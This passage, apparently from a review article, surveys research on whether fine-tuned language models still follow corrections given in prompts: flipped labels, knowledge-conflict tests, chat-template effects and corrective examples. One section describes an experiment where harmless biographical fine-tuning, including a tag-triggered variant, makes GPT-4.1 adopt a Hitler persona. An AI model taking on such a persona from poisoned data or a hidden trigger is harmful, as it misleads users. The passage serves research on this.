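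This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a model with a firm default that users can still override by asking. It is weaker evidence that the models had lost the ability to distinguish the two sides. The recognition test uses the same two answers as the original training, so a model that defaults to the trained answer fails the test even if it can distinguish them. The free-form answers suggest that something like this happened, because arguing for the opposing view requires some ability to identify it.

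A replication on opinion surveys also casts doubt on the idea that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues took questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, held opposite majority views. They trained Llama-3.1 towards one group's answers. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. On religious questions, steerability fell from 42% to 32% and recognition rose from 14% to 19%, though that test had only 50 questions. Recognition training still raised steerability, to 66% on politics and 78% on religion.

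A simpler explanation is that the recognition training taught the models to use the prompt again. The original training prompts never contained a principle, so training didn't reward the models for using one. In the recognition prompts, the stated principle always determined the right answer. The steering prompts have similar wording, and the researchers note that some of the improvement may be transfer between two closely related tasks. Lee and colleagues' linear attention model similarly stopped using demonstrations because its training prompts contained none.

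### Reversing a trained persona with examples

The experiment closest to the engineer's problem did use demonstrations. Berczi, Kim and colleagues described it in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, written in the first person. Each pair was harmless by itself. One answer, for example, was about being born in Austria near the German border. The model began to identify itself as Hitler, and it also changed its answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

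The researchers then tried to undo this by putting examples in the prompt, each pairing a question with the answer an ordinary assistant would give. In one example, the assistant is asked whether it wears glasses and replies that it is an AI and has no physical form. The researchers tested checkpoints from five epochs (passes through the training data) and had another model score their answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

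After epoch 2, the model claimed to be Hitler 71% of the time without contrary examples, and the examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After epoch 5, the model claimed to be Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%.

Berczi and colleagues interpret this as a change of prior, and a rough calculation supports them. If the contrary examples cut the odds of the persona to a tenth at both checkpoints, its probability would fall from 71% to 20% at epoch 2, but only from 99% to 91% at epoch 5. Equally strong examples would therefore seem to work well at epoch 2 and hardly at all at epoch 5. The match is only approximate, because the calculation concerns the persona and the reported recovery concerns alignment scores. The calculation also doesn't rule out that the examples lost some of their strength.

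In the first two epochs, four or eight contrary examples made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, and only larger numbers weakened the persona. The researchers would have concluded that examples make the problem worse if they had stopped at eight. They suggest that the question-and-answer layout triggered the persona because it resembled the fine-tuning data, and that the content of the answers outweighed this effect only when there were more examples.

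Layout mattered even more in another version of the experiment, where the training data taught the model to act as Hitler only when a pair of tags appeared around the text. Contrary examples inside the same tags cut the persona from 60% to 0%, but it rose to 72% when the examples were untagged. The fall to zero is beyond doubt. The 12-point rise could be due to chance, because each figure comes from about 100 answers to just five questions, but the untagged examples did not help. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model kept separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text, so evidence in one format did not change its beliefs about the other.

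If an ordinary assistant's unwanted habit is tied to the chat format, demonstrations pasted in as plain text may correct it less than demonstrations formatted as earlier conversation turns. The experiment doesn't test this, but an engineer could easily try both.

The same post also gives evidence that in-context examples can easily change how post-trained models behave. Without any further fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct identified as Hitler half the time after about six biographical facts in its prompt. GPT-4.1 did so about 90% of the time when given enough facts. Other material, including up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, had essentially no effect. The post suggests that examples work best when they point to a character the model already knows well from pretraining. An "AI assistant" is such a character, so the reversal experiment may have been a fairly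 easy case. Some models also showed signs of knowing that they were imitating someone, which makes it harder to tell whether the facts changed what they believed or led them to play a role.

Berczi and colleagues reported the reversal result in a forum post, based on one model and one persona. They promised code and evaluation details in a later full paper. Two later papers, discussed below, used their method of creating personas with biographical facts, but to induce personas rather than to remove trained ones.

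### Erased or left unused

A fine-tuned model that no longer follows its prompt may have lost the ability to do so, or may still have the ability but not use it. In the second case, a better prompt or a little more training can get the model to follow its prompt again.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuned models retain much of what they seem to have forgotten but no longer use it. In their account, a model first infers which task the prompt poses, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The mT5 model that answered trivia questions with "True" would then have mistaken the questions for a different task. To test this idea, they translated prompts into other languages, making them less similar to the mostly English fine-tuning data. This recovered some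 of the in-context learning that instruction tuning had seemed to remove.

Measurements of models' internal activations support the same conclusion. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes an attempt to use fine-tuning to delete a model's ability to write stories with a plot twist. The model got worse at such stories, but simple classifiers could still identify them from its internal activations. With a low learning rate (smaller weight changes at each step), none of the fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of this information.

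Such information helps only if the model uses it, and Li and colleagues' small networks hardly did after supervised fine-tuning. It is better to test whether the model still uses this information.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test over the whole course of training. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol can expand into several equivalent sequences, much like synonyms, and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these synonyms. The models soon stopped producing the missing half. But when missing synonyms appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still use them to predict what came next. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it also began to fade.

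The models stopped producing the missing synonyms because the training data gave a clear signal to do so, but their ability to understand those synonyms faded because random noise in the updates slowly moved the weights. The time before the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time before understanding faded was inversely proportional to its square, so halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a transformer that they trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

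The experiment shows that models can still understand a suppressed pattern after fine-tuning, but not that demonstrations can bring the behaviour back. When a sequence consisted entirely of missing synonyms, the models did not come to expect another one, and their predictions for such sequences got worse from early in fine-tuning. However, one choice of synonym in this language carries no information about the next, so training had never taught the models to use earlier choices to predict later ones.

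The kind of training also affects how deep the change goes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures. They then scored the models' internal responses to claims that the figures believed but that are now known to be false, on a scale from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones). Supervised fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.05, and the model defended the claims 14% of the time when challenged. A longer procedure that included DPO raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Part of this behaviour came from the prompt, which also told the model whom to play during these tests.

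The epoch-5 result of Berczi and colleagues suggests that a persona can be hard to remove with examples even if it barely changes what a model represents as true, although the models and training data were different. A strong habit can resist demonstrations even when the model's knowledge is intact.

These results make disuse the more likely explanation after short fine-tuning, and the quick recovery of steerability in the cultural-values experiment fits that. But the damage may not always be reversible. Arora and colleagues' small networks lost tasks that no number of demonstrations restored, and the slow fading that Luo and colleagues observed means that long training can eventually remove an ability the model had at first only stopped using.

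### Narrow training and commercial post-training

The variety of tasks in commercial post-training probably helps preserve in-context learning. When Wang and colleagues added English-to-French translation to the True/False task, accuracy on trivia with one demonstration was 15.8%, compared with 17.6% originally and 0.15% after training on the True/False task alone. But scores for translation into German still fell from 4.0 to 0.9, and scores for news summaries fell from 6.4 to 0.4. In-context learning held up best on tasks whose answers resembled those in the training mix.

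The cultural-values experiment is also unrealistic because every example in its supervised fine-tuning favoured the same side, whereas real raters disagree. Dierking and colleagues imitated this disagreement in their RLHF runs by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With a quarter reversed and the weakest penalty, the models still chose the majority's side 93% of the time by default, about as often as with unanimous raters. The reward model had learned to score the majority's side higher on nearly every question. With 45% reversed, the models chose the majority's side 70% of the time. These figures don't measure how steerable the resulting models were.

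Some parts of commercial post-training push consistently in one direction. Developers want a model to identify as an AI assistant, keep a certain tone and refuse certain requests, whatever the topic. The one-sided experiments are probably a better guide to these habits than to the sarcasm classifier, since probably no one trained the model to take sarcasm literally. Even for these habits, the evidence is thin, because Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once and the variation between runs is unknown.

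Resistance can also spread well beyond the training data. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to ignore biographical facts about Hitler, using 200 prompts containing such facts and 200 ordinary instructions. With two of the four methods they tested, the model stopped adopting any of 44 personas from facts in its prompt, including 43 personas that had not appeared in training.

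## Experiments with corrections stated as facts or beliefs

An operator can also correct a model by stating a fact in the prompt. Researchers study this with knowledge-conflict tests, in which the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. In one example, a passage describes an earthquake in 2030 that destroyed much of Kabul and led the Afghan government to move the capital to Herat, and the prompt then asks for the capital of Afghanistan. The model has followed the prompt if it answers "Herat" rather than "Kabul", the answer it learned in training. Context reliance is the share of such questions on which a model follows the prompt.

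A high score is weak evidence that a model can be corrected if the model never knew the competing answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in their test, so these models had no memory to overcome when a prompt named the wrong author. The test is also easier than learning from demonstrations, because the model can succeed by repeating a word from the prompt, whereas the sarcasm classifier has to infer a rule and apply it to new comments.

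### Context reliance rises and then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) used the Kabul passage and others like it to track how models' reliance on context changed during instruction tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data, and tested a checkpoint every 50 steps. One test had 400 questions about invented world events, and another used altered biographies of 500 real people. A third used instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

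Early in training on TULU, Llama 2's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35% while the model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. On the invented world events alone, context reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined. The same rise and fall appeared across the model families and datasets.

The final 35% is slightly above the starting 30%. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that instruction tuning made little difference or helped a little. The drop is from an earlier stage of the same training, so these results don't show that the finished model follows its prompt less than the base model did.

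Goyal and colleagues found evidence against several simple explanations for the fall in context reliance. Reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, which makes ordinary overfitting unlikely. About 5% of the Alpaca examples mention countries or capitals, but removing them didn't stop the fall on questions about capitals. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't stop the fall either.

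Too little practice at using a context doesn't seem to explain the drop in context reliance. Only about 30% of the Alpaca examples include a context, but reliance also fell when the researchers trained on those examples alone. It even fell during training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

The drop in context reliance depended on whether the model needed the context to answer the training examples. A model can say which country Lionel Messi plays for without reading a supplied overview of his career, but it can't rank players by their scores without the table of scores. To find examples that didn't require the context, the researchers hid it, measured how well the model could still predict each response, and removed the quarter of the examples that it predicted best. With those examples removed, context reliance barely fell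 on Alpaca and didn't fall on SQuAD.

### How redundant examples draw attention away

To explain this, Goyal and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens, such as "Bangkok" (the context), "Thailand" (the subject of the question) and "capital". The model adds up what each token suggests, weighted by the attention that token gets. It recalls facts from pretraining through the subject, so if it learned the capital of Thailand, "Thailand" alone suggests "Bangkok".

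In simplified form, a training example pushes attention towards the context in proportion to

$$(1-p)(c-s)$$

Here p is the probability the model already gives to the right answer, c is how strongly the context suggests that answer, and s is how strongly the subject suggests it. A negative value shifts attention towards the subject. Examples that the model already gets right have little effect because 1 − p is close to zero for them.

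Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and two training examples. The model needs the context to answer the first (c = 10, s = 0). In the second, the context repeats something the model knows even better from memory (c = 6, s = 10). When attention is evenly split, the model gives the right answer a probability of 13% in the first example and 75% in the second. The pushes are 8.7 and −1.0, so attention moves towards the context. With 95% of attention on the context, the probabilities are 93% and 33%, and the pushes are 0.7 and −2.7. The second example now has the larger effect, so attention moves back towards the subject, which makes the remembered answer more likely in a knowledge-conflict test.

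The proof covers only two training steps, at a suitably chosen learning rate and with the value weights, which determine what each token contributes to the prediction, frozen. In the example above, sufficiently small steps would bring the context's share of attention to about 82% and leave it there, so a long decline must have another cause. A likely cause is that real training also changes the value weights, so the model memorises answers it first had to read from the context. Examples that once required the context then no longer do. Questions without context also shift attention towards the subject.

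Llama 2's average attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, though Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in its answers. Lee, Yoon and colleagues also found, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, that the training data matters, since models trained on examples with a context relied more on the prompt and less on memory than models trained without one.

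### The effect of the chat template

Chat assistants normally receive prompts in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that these markers can make a post-trained model worse at using its prompt. They tested the base and post-trained versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models had to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text, across 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

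Most of the post-trained models did worse than their base models with the template, but made up much or all of the difference without it. The base version of Llama 2 13B recalled 98.9% of the hidden keywords, while the post-trained version recalled 96.1% without the template and 91.5% with it. For a model with a 32,000-token context window, the figures were 100%, 99.3% and 84.7%. At least one post-trained model beat its base version even with the template.

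These models had mostly kept the ability to find the sentence but used it less reliably in chat format. Wang and colleagues looked at attention heads that normally focus on the user's text. With the chat template, these heads attended less to that text and more to the start of the assistant's answer, which the researchers had supplied. Artificially raising attention to the user's text increased Llama 2 13B's recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. The shift in attention therefore seems to explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it.

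Wang and colleagues attribute this bias to training responses that barely depend on what the user wrote. By their measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three common datasets had responses that relied heavily on the user's text. Goyal and colleagues similarly blame redundant contexts.

The hidden sentence doesn't conflict with the model's prior, so a strong prior can't explain these failures. A model that overlooks part of its prompt gets less evidence from it, whatever its prior. The experiment is therefore one of the few signs that post-training can reduce the evidence a model gets from its prompt, at least in chat format and with long prompts.

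### Terse claims and coherent passages

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka et al., 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models on two kinds of false claim. Terse claims were single sentences, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." Coherent claims were short passages that said the same thing with supporting detail, such as Messi's career in the NBA. Each prompt ended just before the answer, for example with "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

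| Model | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, instruction-tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning lowered context reliance by 41 to 50 points with the terse claim, but the difference almost disappeared in two of the three models with the coherent passage. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made the models less likely to accept bare contradictions, but that they still readily accept contradictions backed by apparent evidence. If so, a measured drop in context reliance can partly reflect a reasonable tendency to reject unsupported claims, and the same model might accept a true correction that comes with an explanation.

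However, the passages differed from the single sentences not only in giving supporting detail but also in repeating the false answer three to five times. Fouilhé and colleagues found that repetition alone can have a large effect. When they stated a false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model they tested favoured it on 85% to 97% of questions. Those were base models, so we don't know how much repetition would sway an instruction-tuned one. A researcher could separate the effects of detail and repetition by comparing a passage of evidence with a bare claim repeated equally often.

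The gap may also have nearly disappeared partly because of a ceiling effect. Rates close to 100% can differ by only a few percentage points, even when the odds differ substantially. For Llama, instruction tuning cut the odds of following the prompt by a factor of about 5.8 with the terse claim and 2.8 with the passage. For Gemma, the factors were about 11 and 3. For Qwen, the odds fell even more with the passage than with the terse claim. These odds describe a set of prompts, not any one question, but they suggest that the resistance remained and that the passage usually outweighed it. A lower prior combined with strong evidence would produce this pattern.

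The terse prompts may also have made the base models look more persuadable than they are. The prompt contains the claim that Messi plays basketball, followed by the start of the same sentence. A base model can complete the sentence by copying, whether or not it internally represents the claim as true. Some of the drop after instruction tuning could therefore come from a weaker tendency to copy.

### The same attention heads with different weights

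Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that affect which answer a model gives when the prompt conflicts with what it memorised. In each model, some heads promote the answer in the prompt and others promote the memorised one. Eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after instruction tuning, and only two or three heads per model switched from promoting one answer to promoting the other. The connections between components changed more, especially in Qwen.

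The researchers then suppressed heads to check that they affected the answer. Suppressing the five main heads that favour the prompt lowered context reliance by 31 to 83 points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the instruction-tuned ones, which relied less on context to begin with. Suppressing random heads from similar layers had almost no effect on average. Suppressing the heads that favour memory raised context reliance by 4 to 25 points.

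Instruction tuning therefore seems to have changed how much influence these heads have without replacing them. This fits the other evidence that short or moderate fine-tuning leaves abilities in place but makes models use them less. The experiment covered only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and well over half of its prompts were about athletes' sports.

### Wording and model family

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways to present a correction. They generated a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts and expressed it in forms such as a plain assertion, a rumour, a command to remember and a quotation from an authority. They analysed 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. A model counted as persuaded only if it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in separate yes-or-no questions. The researchers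 excluded facts that the model had not already known.

Base models usually followed the false claims at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. Qwen3 8B was a clear exception, since its instruction-tuned version followed them 18.1 points more often on average. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B was more easily swayed than the instruction-tuned version by claims that expressed certainty or doubt, but less easily swayed by claims that cited a source. These comparisons are not exact, because each version was tested only on the facts it knew.

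Averaged over all the models, the most persuasive forms included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority, and language meant for children. The effect of language meant for children is hard to explain as a judgment about evidence. Reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive. A model can accept that sentence and still answer "Paris", because the brother could be wrong, so some of the resistance in these tests comes from correctly reading a weak claim.

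Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect of post-training also depends on the model family. Without using a chat template, they gave 31 models prompts containing a false fact followed by a question about it. Post-training made Qwen3 models answer from memory 12.7 points less often on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 do so 20.9 points more often. Qwen3 8B followed the prompt more after post-training, as Du and colleagues also found. Within a family, the results varied widely with model size and topic.

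The wording at the end of the prompt sometimes mattered more than post-training. After reading a false capital, the post-trained Qwen3 14B never answered from memory when the prompt continued with a question and "A:". It answered from memory 71% of the time when the prompt continued with "The capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country, and 95% of the time when that phrase began with "Of course". Pandere and colleagues tested their terse claims only with continuations like "The capital of Poland is". If they had asked questions instead, they might have found a smaller or even reversed effect of instruction tuning.

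Stronger post-trained models can be very easy to correct with a single sentence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, each preceded by a false answer stated as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that setting, Claude gave up its answer on 95% of the most obscure facts but only 72% of the best-known ones, as expected if models have stronger priors about well-known facts.

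An explicit instruction had a larger effect than either. All five models followed the false statement every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. The experiment had no base models, so it can't show what post-training changed. The near-perfect rates are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the models could correctly answer only 40% to 62% of the questions from their own knowledge. Still, the rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training makes models broadly resistant to correction.

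### From stated facts to demonstrations

The scepticism in these experiments probably matters less for demonstrations. A model can reject "Messi plays basketball" because it contradicts facts learned in training. The engineer's "negative" label on a sarcastic comment contradicts no such fact, because it mostly shows how the company wants comments sorted. Flipped labels are closer to the false statements. A model could treat "negative" next to "wonderful film" as a mistake, which may explain some of the resistance to flipped labels in post-trained models.

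The account based on redundant training examples should extend more easily to demonstrations. A demonstration is redundant if the model would have given the same answer without it, just as a passage is redundant if the model has already learned the information in it. Many of the demonstrations in Flan-PaLM's training were probably redundant, so Goyal and colleagues' theory would predict the model's resistance to flipped labels, although they didn't test demonstrations.

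The chat template could also matter. An engineer who pastes eight comments into a chat puts them in the user's text, and Wang and colleagues saw attention to that text drop. The effect may be small, because eight short comments are much easier to find than one sentence in a long document. Formatting the comments as earlier conversation turns might reduce the effect further, because the labels would then be part of the assistant's text.

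The findings about attention heads are the least certain to apply to corrections stated as facts. Davidson and colleagues found that demonstrations and written instructions rely on largely different heads, and stated facts may rely on a third set. If so, instruction tuning could reduce the weight of the heads that carry a stated fact without affecting those that respond to demonstrations.

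## Attempts to correct model errors with examples, and the alternative of retraining

Researchers who reverse labels or give the wrong capital for a country in a prompt create the conflict they study. Engineers usually face mistakes that a model makes on its own, which may respond differently to correction. A few studies have collected such mistakes and tried to fix them through the prompt. In the largest of these studies, most of the mistakes remained, though examples worked much better on some tasks than on others.

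### Retesting errors in labelling toxic comments

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses five datasets of comments from social media, game chat, a news site and a discussion forum, which define toxicity differently. One counts only attacks on a group, for instance over race or religion, while another counts any rude comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A model that applies its own definition to all five will therefore mislabel comments in some of them.

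Given only the name of the task, nine models each labelled 1,000 comments per dataset and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They mislabelled about 20% of the comments. The researchers then repeated the task with the dataset's own definition in the prompt, with four random examples (two for each label), or with both. They also tried definitions from other datasets to see whether the models would follow a wrong one.

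The new prompts fixed an average of 34.8% of the original errors. This average seems to include the borrowed definitions, because the total counts each error eight times and only three of the prompts gave correct information. But the correct definition alone gives a similar figure. It changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two labels, every change either fixes an error or creates one, so the definition must have fixed about 6.5 errors per hundred comments, a third of the original errors, and created about 4.8 new ones.

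The share of errors fixed can therefore be misleading by itself. A borrowed definition of hate speech led Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, to change many of its labels. This corrected 73.7% of its errors but also made 21.0% of its correct answers wrong.

Confident errors were the hardest to fix. The prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors that models had made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Errors with very low confidence also tended to persist, and many of these were fragments of game chat, such as "noob", that are hard to classify without the rest of the conversation. Models could learn just as much from examples when they are confident and still correct fewer of their confident errors, because those errors take stronger evidence to reverse. If the stated confidence is taken at face value, correcting an error at 65% requires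 shifting the odds by a factor of about 2, while correcting one at 95% requires a factor of 19.

Some of the confident errors may also be mistakes in the datasets, or comments on which people disagree. Four random examples can hardly teach a model to reproduce a label that another annotator would not have chosen. They are also a weak test of correction by example because an engineer would pick examples similar to the comments the model got wrong.

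Casanova and colleagues also tried correcting errors over three turns. They sampled 100 errors per dataset from each of six models. They added a few labelled examples in the first turn and the definition in the second, then asked the model to reconsider in the third. At each turn, the model's earlier answers and confidence ratings remained in its context.

| Errors fixed by | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
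|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled errors | 7.5% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| Errors above 90% confidence | 2.0% | 7.1% | 8.5% |

By the second turn, the models had both the examples and the definition, yet they had fixed only about half as many errors as they did when given the definition in a single prompt. This is likely because they could see their earlier answers. Jeripity Venkata likewise found that models followed a false statement less often after they had answered the question in an earlier turn.

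All nine models were instruction-tuned. The paper includes base versions of two of them, but only in a check on memorised text. The study therefore shows that post-trained models keep many of their errors when given better prompts, but cannot establish whether post-training is the cause. Casanova and colleagues call for a comparison with matched base models. Toxicity is also an awkward test case, because developers train models to be cautious about it and some of the resistance may be deliberate.

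The results were better on two other tasks, detecting irony in tweets and telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Four examples fixed 45.0% of the errors there and raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%, which implies that they made only about 3% of the correct answers wrong. A written definition raised accuracy only to 68.5%. This suggests that examples could help the sarcasm classifier, although the paper combines the results for the two tasks, so the improvement on irony alone could be smaller.

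Accuracy also depends on how well a model's existing understanding of a concept fits the task. The researchers asked each model to describe the concept in its own words and measured how closely the description matched the dataset's definition. Models with closer descriptions tended to be more accurate, after adjusting for dataset difficulty (r = 0.41). With four examples in the prompt, the correlation was, if anything, stronger (r = 0.62). Examples evidently did not make up for a poor initial fit, so an engineer whose model keeps making errors despite examples might do better to try a different model.

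### Showing a model its own wrong answers

*Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tested whether showing a model its errors helps it correct them, using four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters and 17 text classification datasets. Each prompt had eight examples. In the ordinary version, each example gave a text and its correct label. The corrective version also included the label the model had predicted for each text. It then gave the new text with the model's first prediction and asked for the correct label.

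The researchers varied how many of the eight examples the model had originally got wrong. The table shows macro-F1 scores for two models on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Macro-F1 is close to accuracy on a balanced task like this one.

| Examples the model first got wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, corrective | GPT-J 6B, ordinary | GPT-J 6B, corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.6 | 91.6 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
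| 25% | 91.2 | 90.7 | 72.5 | 73.9 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 86.3 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| 75% | 85.2 | 40.5 | 68.9 | 41.2 |
| 100% | 86.0 | 12.9 | 71.7 | 21.0 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models. The scores of Llama and Qwen2.5 7B suggest, more specifically, that these two models followed the examples closely and learned a rule nobody intended, as can happen whenever demonstrations fit more than one rule. When all eight examples are corrections, they perfectly fit the rule "the first answer is always wrong." Llama's first answers scored 86.0, so reversing every one of them would give about 14, and the model scored 12.9. For Qwen2.5 7B, reversal would give 9.4, and it scored 9.9. The score of GPT-J, a base model, also collapsed, so this failure doesn't depend on post-training.

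DBpedia, which has 14 topics, is an exception to the paper's description of the corrective version as consistently worse. Llama scored 86.6 there with 75% corrections and 81.6 with ordinary demonstrations of the same texts. Mistral and Qwen also gained at 50% and 75%. The wrong labels may have helped by showing the models more of the 14 topic names than eight correct labels could. At 100%, the scores collapsed on DBpedia too.

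Even with correct labels, examples the model had misclassified worked no better in the prompt than easier ones. Scores stayed about level or fell slightly as the share of hard examples rose. But the scores were averages over all kinds of text, so an improvement on the specific errors an engineer had collected to use as demonstrations might not show up in them. Eight sarcastic comments, for example, could fix the model's errors on sarcasm and leave the average almost unchanged.

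Wrong answers in a prompt can also make a model more likely to repeat them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied small models working as agents, which act by calling software tools. When a call failed, the usual practice was to leave the call and its error message in the record and let the model continue. This raised the probability that the model would repeat the failed call from 0.06 to 0.54. Telling the model not to repeat the call made no difference. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again did not solve the problem either, because it restored the prompt that had produced the failure. Gumaan concludes that the prompt has to change after a failure, but not by adding the failed action. For the sarcasm classifier, that would mean showing "negative" next to each comment and leaving out the mistaken "positive".

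### Adding the reason for a correction

A correct label shows the right answer but not the reason for it. In *VERB-ICL*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) attached notes to examples that a model had got wrong. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, wrote each note, explaining the mistake and how to handle similar cases. The tasks included marking disease names in medical text and translating requests into formal commands, where the right output depends partly on conventions people made up. For each new input, the method retrieved eight relevant examples from a labelled pool, along with any notes attached to them.

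With a pool of 64 examples, adding notes raised GPT-4o-mini's average score over six datasets from 53.6 to 56.0. The gain was small but appeared on every dataset. Unlike the bare wrong labels in corrective in-context learning, a note can show which feature of the text the model misread, so fewer rules fit the examples.

In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) got larger gains from human-written explanations. They grouped a model's errors by similarity, took one from the middle of each group, and had annotators write explanations until the model answered correctly. Another model summarised these 4 to 11 explanations into a short passage placed before every new question. Across 11 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose by 8.7 points on a test of counterfactual reasoning, 1.5 on grade-school mathematics and 11.8 on following instructions about how to reason.

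The gain depended heavily on which errors the researchers explained. When they explained the same number of errors chosen at random, the average gain almost vanished, and accuracy on mathematics fell by 5.7 points. The annotators also discarded any error that they could not fix after several attempts and moved on to a similar one, so the results don't show how many errors explanation would fail to fix.

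Avsian and colleagues also tested ordinary demonstrations. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problem that the model had solved correctly and put its solution in the prompt. This single demonstration raised accuracy by 5.6, 3.2 and 8.1 points on the same three tests. The gain was larger than the gain from explanations on mathematics and fairly close to it on the other two tests.

Feedback about the specific answer can help too. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that all four models tested solved more of 32 programming problems that models often failed when they received error messages and details of failed tests. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved most. With this feedback, a model can learn what its program did when it ran, which it could not have known otherwise. But the feedback repairs one program at a time and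 may not prevent the same mistake in the next one. Leading models also struggled to use corrective feedback on difficult reasoning tasks, according to *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026).

### Correcting the weights instead

If the prompt doesn't fully work, the engineer can retrain the model, which corrects it for every user of that version. But examples are easier to revise, which Bai and colleagues consider an advantage when conventions change. If the company later decides that mild sarcasm counts as neutral, the engineer only has to edit a few labels.

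Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning takes a lot of compute during training, while in-context learning takes a lot at each use. If each labelled comment takes 25 tokens, eight of them add 200 tokens to each query, or 200 million tokens over a million queries. Storing the processed examples for reuse can reduce the computation, but a busy service may still find it cheaper to retrain once.

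It is less clear which method generalizes better to new inputs. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, the model was given facts about invented celebrities in the form "Daphne Barrington is the director of this film" and then asked to name the film's director. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it then tended to give names that had appeared as answers during training.

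In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on simple logical deductions and, by a smaller margin, on a set of facts about 110 renamed categories of animals and objects. But it barely helped when the model was given only the larger category that a new category belonged to and had to infer everything else. The best results often came from combining the methods, by having a model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched or beat in-context learning on many of the tests.

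Lampinen and colleagues tested new facts, most of them about made-up words, so the model had no earlier answer to replace. Their result shows that in-context learning can be more flexible than retraining once the model accepts the information, but not that examples would be better at overriding a learned behavior.

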